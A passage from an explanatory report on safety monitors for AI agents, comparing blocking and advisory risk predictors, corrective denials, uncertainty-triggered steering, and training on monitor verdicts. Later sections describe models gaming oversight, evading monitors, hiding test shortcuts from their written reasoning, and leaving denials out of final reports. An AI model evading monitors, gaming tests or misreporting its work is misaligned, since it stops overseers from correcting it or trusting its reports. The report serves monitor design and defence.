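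Agents may not do so. Zhao and colleagues compared blocking with an advisory version that let the agent consult the predictor and then decide for itself. The table shows scores out of 100 on simulated office work.

| Agent | Safety, no predictor | Safety, advisory | Safety, blocking | Completion, no predictor | Completion, blocking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 | 73.4 | 85.1 | 83.6 | 82.4 |
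| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 69.5 | 70.1 | 72.2 | 88.1 | 88.2 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 64.4 | 62.5 | 74.5 | 85.7 | 77.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 72.5 | 75.1 | 78.3 | 89.8 | 85.2 |

Blocking improved safety for all four agents, while optional advice helped two and hurt two. One reason is that agents had to request the advice and did so in only 25% to 47% of runs. The experiment therefore didn't test warnings that always appear. Blocking used about six times as many tokens as running without the predictor. On simulated household tasks, even blocking had mixed effects. The share of runs that completed the task with confirmed safety rose from 20% to 33% for Gemini but fell from 28% to 21% for GLM.

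A low risk score can influence an agent as much as a warning can. In one run, an agent consulted the predictor before filing a compliance report and received a risk score of zero. It then filed the report, and the benchmark recorded a violation of an access rule. The researchers chose this case as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often this happens. But an agent may treat a low score as permission, even if the score is low only because the monitor lacked the relevant facts. When a monitor finds no problem, it can let the action run without sending the agent a score.

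Requests are more specific than warnings because they tell the agent what to do next. Before an agent deletes fourteen branches, a monitor could ask it to list the ones with unmerged work, to ask the user whether they meant the remote branches, or to save a copy of each branch.

In several research designs, the monitor tells the agent how to proceed. The monitor in *GuardianAgentBench* (2026) can pass a call, block it or return a correction, for example that the call lacks a required user ID. After a limited number of retries, the system blocks the call permanently and sends a person the full history, including the earlier corrections. *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* (2026) asks the agent to revise its plan if the task is fixable, and tells it to stop calling tools and explain its refusal in plain text if the task is unacceptable. In *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic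 Systems* (2026), an agent whose email is blocked receives the reason (the email could leak sensitive data under the influence of untrusted text) and advice not to email outside addresses, so that it doesn't waste time on retries.

Software can sometimes find a safer version of a denied call. Sankar and colleagues had a program search for small changes that would make the call acceptable. Of 252 denials caused by a wrong value in the call, it found a permitted version for 88, typically within 2 milliseconds. Most of these corrections sent a refund to the customer's original payment method. The agents never received the corrected calls, so the experiment can't show how much they would have helped. In 22 of the 88 cases, the agent later made the corrected call by itself. Of those 22 tasks, 16 succeeded, compared with 7 of the other 66, but the agents that found the correction may have been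 doing better anyway.

A monitor's suggestion also has to be something the agent can carry out. In one of Zhao and colleagues' household tasks, an agent wanted to pour water into a mug beside a live power strip. The monitor blocked this and recommended switching off the strip, but the simulation didn't allow the agent to do so. When the agent proposed pouring again, the predictor's output mentioned the live strip but rated the risk at 0.45, below the blocking threshold of 0.7. The pour went ahead and failed the safety check. Because the precaution had failed and the danger was unchanged, the monitor should have blocked the pour again or asked a person.

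### Steering agents that are uncertain

Some systems send the agent a message when it is highly uncertain, before it has proposed anything that a monitor would block. Li, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *From Uncertainty to Action*, tested when this helps. They recorded 1,864 runs by two agents, based on Gemma and Qwen models, on three sets of tasks: writing code that operates simulated apps, doing chores in a simulated household and shopping online. For each step except the last, they replayed the run up to that point, inserted one message and let the agent continue to the end. The messages came from four sources: the agent's own reflection on its goal, a critic, a stronger model that wrote the next action, and an adviser with notes on past failures. This produced about 82,000 alternative endings.

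Fourteen measures of uncertainty, all based on the agent's token probabilities, together distinguished failed runs from successful ones moderately well on the app tasks, with an AUROC of up to 0.73. But no single measure reliably identified the step at which a message would help. The best one ordered the steps of a typical failed run only slightly better than chance, with a correlation of 0.15. Messages helped most in the middle of a run, whereas the agent's first clear mistake usually came in the last third.

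On the app tasks, a message at a random step also lowered the average score of otherwise successful runs by up to 0.14 for Gemma and 0.32 for Qwen, on a scale from 0 to 1.

Li and colleagues therefore trained a system, VoS (Value of Steering), to predict how much a message at each step would change the final result. It intervenes only if the predicted gain is above a threshold. They set the threshold so that VoS would interrupt no more than a chosen share of successful runs, between 5% and 30%. VoS scored higher than no intervention in all 12 combinations of agent, task set and timing, by an average of 7.8 points. It also beat the best of five existing methods that use uncertainty as a trigger in 11 of the 12, by an average of 2.9 points. By contrast, a single interruption in every run lowered Qwen's score on the app tasks by 9.9 points.

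The study measured whether agents completed their tasks, not whether they caused harm, and it used the agent's uncertainty instead of a monitor's. But it distinguishes the chance that something is wrong from the benefit of intervening, which a monitor's developer could also confuse. In the first example, a monitor flags 9 harmful and about 100 harmless actions a day. Suppose it sends a warning each time, each needless warning wastes five minutes, and half of the correct warnings prevent the harm. The warnings then waste about 500 minutes a day and prevent 4.5 harmful actions, so they are worthwhile only if a harmful action would waste at least about 110 minutes.

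### How much to tell the agent

A detailed denial helps an honest agent, but it could also help one trying to get past the monitor. OpenAI describes a related behavior, "oversight gaming", in which a model reasons about how it will be graded or monitored and acts on that reasoning in a way that undermines the evaluation. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra was less likely than its predecessor to include incriminating information in its written reasoning, and that it could sometimes evade internal monitors when researchers told it to sabotage a task. Most of this evidence comes from tests in which researchers instructed the model to evade monitoring, so it demonstrates a capability without establishing how the model usually behaves.

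Giving an agent a detailed verdict is riskier when the agent can fake what the monitor checks for. In the system that Sankar and colleagues built, the customer has to confirm on a separate screen, so the agent can't satisfy a rule by writing that the customer agreed. Each confirmation covers one exact action and works only once. A dishonest agent can't exploit being told that a confirmation is missing, as long as the record of confirmations is reliable. In the experiment, however, another model stood in for the confirmation screen and sometimes recorded consent incorrectly.

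Giving an agent a detailed explanation of the verdict is riskier when the verdict depends on the request's wording, because the agent can reword the request without making the action any safer. A developer can tell the agent which rule applies, what evidence is missing and which next step would be acceptable, but keep the score, the threshold and the monitor's full reasoning in a log for people. An honest agent loses little, because it can correct its action without knowing how close it came to approval.

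The experiments are only weak evidence about this risk. In Sankar and colleagues' study, an AI judge found policy violations in 6.5% of runs with detailed denials and 5.6% with bare ones, a difference that could be due to chance. In Ma and colleagues' test, no attack succeeded when the agent received full reasons. But neither study used an agent that set out to deceive its monitor. A developer could test the risk by giving agents a forbidden side task and comparing how often they complete it with bare and detailed denials. OpenAI watches for attempts to game Auto-review, and its limit on repeated denials restricts how much an agent can learn from them in one turn.

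### When developers train on the monitor's output

A denial affects what the agent does for the rest of the session. If a developer also uses the monitor's output as a reward or penalty in training, that output changes the model itself. Training can then teach the agent to avoid harmful actions, to avoid getting caught, or both, and the monitor's own figures look equally good in each case.

In one of Google's training runs, a penalty for taking shortcuts, such as exploiting a flaw in a test instead of solving the problem, also applied to the model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but signs of shortcuts in the solutions increased by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model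 did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If the signs of shortcuts in the solutions track the number of shortcuts the model took, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start of training there were 126 at the end, and the number that the model's written reasoning didn't mention rose from about 11 to 46. A monitor that relied on this reasoning would have missed about four times as many shortcuts at the end as at the start, while the drop in suspicious words made the model look better behaved.

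The run was small and didn't contribute to any released model. However, in a comparable run where the penalty no longer applied to the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, which is evidence that the penalty caused the change.

A monitor that judges actions may be harder to fool in this way, because an agent can omit a deletion from its reasoning but the deletion will still appear in its tool calls. The agent could still learn to prefer harmful actions that the monitor tends to miss. A developer who trains on one monitor's verdicts can check for this with a second monitor that isn't used in training. If the first monitor flags fewer actions over time but the second doesn't, the agent has probably learned to evade the first monitor while still taking harmful actions.

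Training could also teach an agent to leave denials out of its final report if the developer rewards reports that make the task look finished. If a monitor stops an agent from deleting three of fourteen branches and the agent reports only that the cleanup is finished, the user will think that all fourteen are gone. The software that enforces the denials has its own record of them and can add it to the agent's final report.
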